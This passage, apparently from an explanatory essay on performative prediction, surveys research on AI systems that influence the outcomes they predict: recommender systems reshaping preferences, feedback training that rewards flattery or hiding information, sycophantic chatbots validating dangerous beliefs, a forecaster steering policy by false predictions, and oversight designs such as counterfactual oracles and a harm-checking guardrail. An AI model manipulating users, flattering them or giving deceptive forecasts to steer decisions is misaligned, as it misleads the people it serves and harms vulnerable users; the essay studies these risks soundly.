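Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him that way, even if he later begins to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

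They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing.

Influence on preferences, like side effects, has to be measured against a baseline. For Carroll and colleagues, the baseline is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. A company could estimate this by randomly withholding recommendations from some users.

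Carroll and colleagues argue that training language models on human feedback can create a similar incentive. People judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, so training can reward flattery or hiding information. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites Cheng and colleagues (2026) on how sycophantic chatbots can harm psychologically vulnerable users by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. That is a reason to worry about chatbots' influence, but it doesn't show that training selected the answers because they changed what users would later approve of. Flattery can earn a good rating immediately, without any lasting change in the user.

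### What should the predictor predict?

A forecaster that ignores its own influence is the easiest to train, but its forecast may become wrong as soon as people read it. In the bank example, announcing the original 10% makes the true chance 18%. Retraining can correct the mismatch only by moving the forecast toward the self-consistent one, which makes a run much more likely.

Aiming directly for a self-consistent forecast avoids the intermediate errors but gives the same 50%. When several forecasts are self-consistent, accuracy alone doesn't determine which to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes avoiding this choice by reporting a set of values instead of one. For the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, an even-handed set would have to include 10%, 60% and 90%, which gives depositors little guidance.

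Sometimes no single forecast stays correct once it is published. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. Distancing prevents an otherwise certain outbreak, so any forecast above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other forecast allows it. The solution is to give two forecasts that both remain correct after publication: many cases without distancing, and few with it.

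Conditional forecasts still have to be interventional, because distancing may look harmful in past records if governments mostly imposed it when they had private warnings of a severe outbreak. The forecaster could also steer the decision by falsely predicting that distancing would fail. Nobody would then try it and discover the error. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is another's loss, so that no predictor gains an advantage by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict.

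In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose asking a "counterfactual oracle" what would happen if nobody read its answer. A random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against the outcome. If people do see the answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it can gain nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is therefore the expected outcome when the answer stays hidden. Because chance decides which answers to hide, the hidden cases form a randomised experiment on the effect of publishing nothing.

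In the bank example, this oracle would announce 10%, and the true chance would become 18%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw its answers.

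This error can be useful in a warning. Someone who asks about a future disaster wants to know what will happen if nobody responds, and hopes the answer turns out wrong. That counterfactual answer is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after the prediction is published.

The design also requires outcomes that an automatic system can check. To learn whether a medical treatment works, someone must test it even when the oracle's recommendation is hidden. Users must also avoid asking another oracle whenever an answer is hidden, because the first oracle may then predict the effects of the second one's answer. A later variant, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), hides answers only in the model the oracle uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers, but the oracle's model must then correctly predict what would happen without them.

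The Scientist AI proposal is meant to remove the incentive from training instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system that explains its observations with causal theories and uses those theories to estimate probabilities, without pursuing goals. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. It can still predict the effects of its answers when asked. A separate program checks each answer against criteria that people can inspect, and withholds it if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

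In the bank example, publishing a forecast of 50% would raise the odds of a run from 1:9 to 1:1, a ninefold increase, so a strict enough threshold would block the forecast. But the predictor has to predict this effect without having trained on the consequences of its own answers. If its data don't show how depositors react to forecasts, removing its incentive to manipulate them won't provide that information.

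Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. One assumption is that the harm would require many coordinated errors. A single published number might be enough to start a bank run, so the proof doesn't cover every harmful forecast. They also measure danger by what can be predicted from the available evidence, which may differ from what actually happens. The predictor can become part of an agent if a user repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carries out the answers.

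### When the world responds to a policy

People can also react to what they expect a system to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, considers a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen. This experiment may well show that careful driving is better, but if the company then makes every car careful, other drivers may learn that they can safely cut in front of its cars. The experiment would miss this reaction because it measured the effect of careful driving only when other drivers didn't know to expect it.

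The experiment estimates P(y | do(a)) while other people's expectations stay the same. The company also needs P(y | do(π)), the distribution of outcomes when it adopts a whole policy π and people can respond to it. Even perfectly randomised actions may not reveal that distribution.

Value-based learners estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its reward estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if, given how the world responds to it, no other action would earn more than the ones it chooses.

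A ratifiable policy can still be a bad one. The researchers use a version of Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which someone predicts a player's choice and fills boxes accordingly. Under their rewards, a car that drives aggressively on a share q of days earns an average of 10q on an aggressive day and 5 + 10q on a careful one. Careful driving earns 5 more on any given day, so a value-based learner that settles on a policy will always drive carefully and earn 5 a day. A car that always drove aggressively would earn 10 a day, because other drivers would stop cutting in.

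Sometimes the learner can't settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller favours and waits there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that almost always goes to the city with the higher estimated reward can't do this, because whichever city it favours becomes the worse choice. A learner that reduces its randomness slowly can often find the right mixture in such problems, but Bell and colleagues construct other problems where it can't settle either.

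A forecaster can face the same problem. If depositors learn that it always announces 0% to keep them calm, the announcement may stop calming them. A forecast that worked in a one-off experiment would then fail as a standing policy.

One alternative is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of individual actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent, designed for small problems, whose world model can include how the environment responds to the agent's policy. Learning that response from real people would be much slower, because they need time to notice each new policy and adjust to it.
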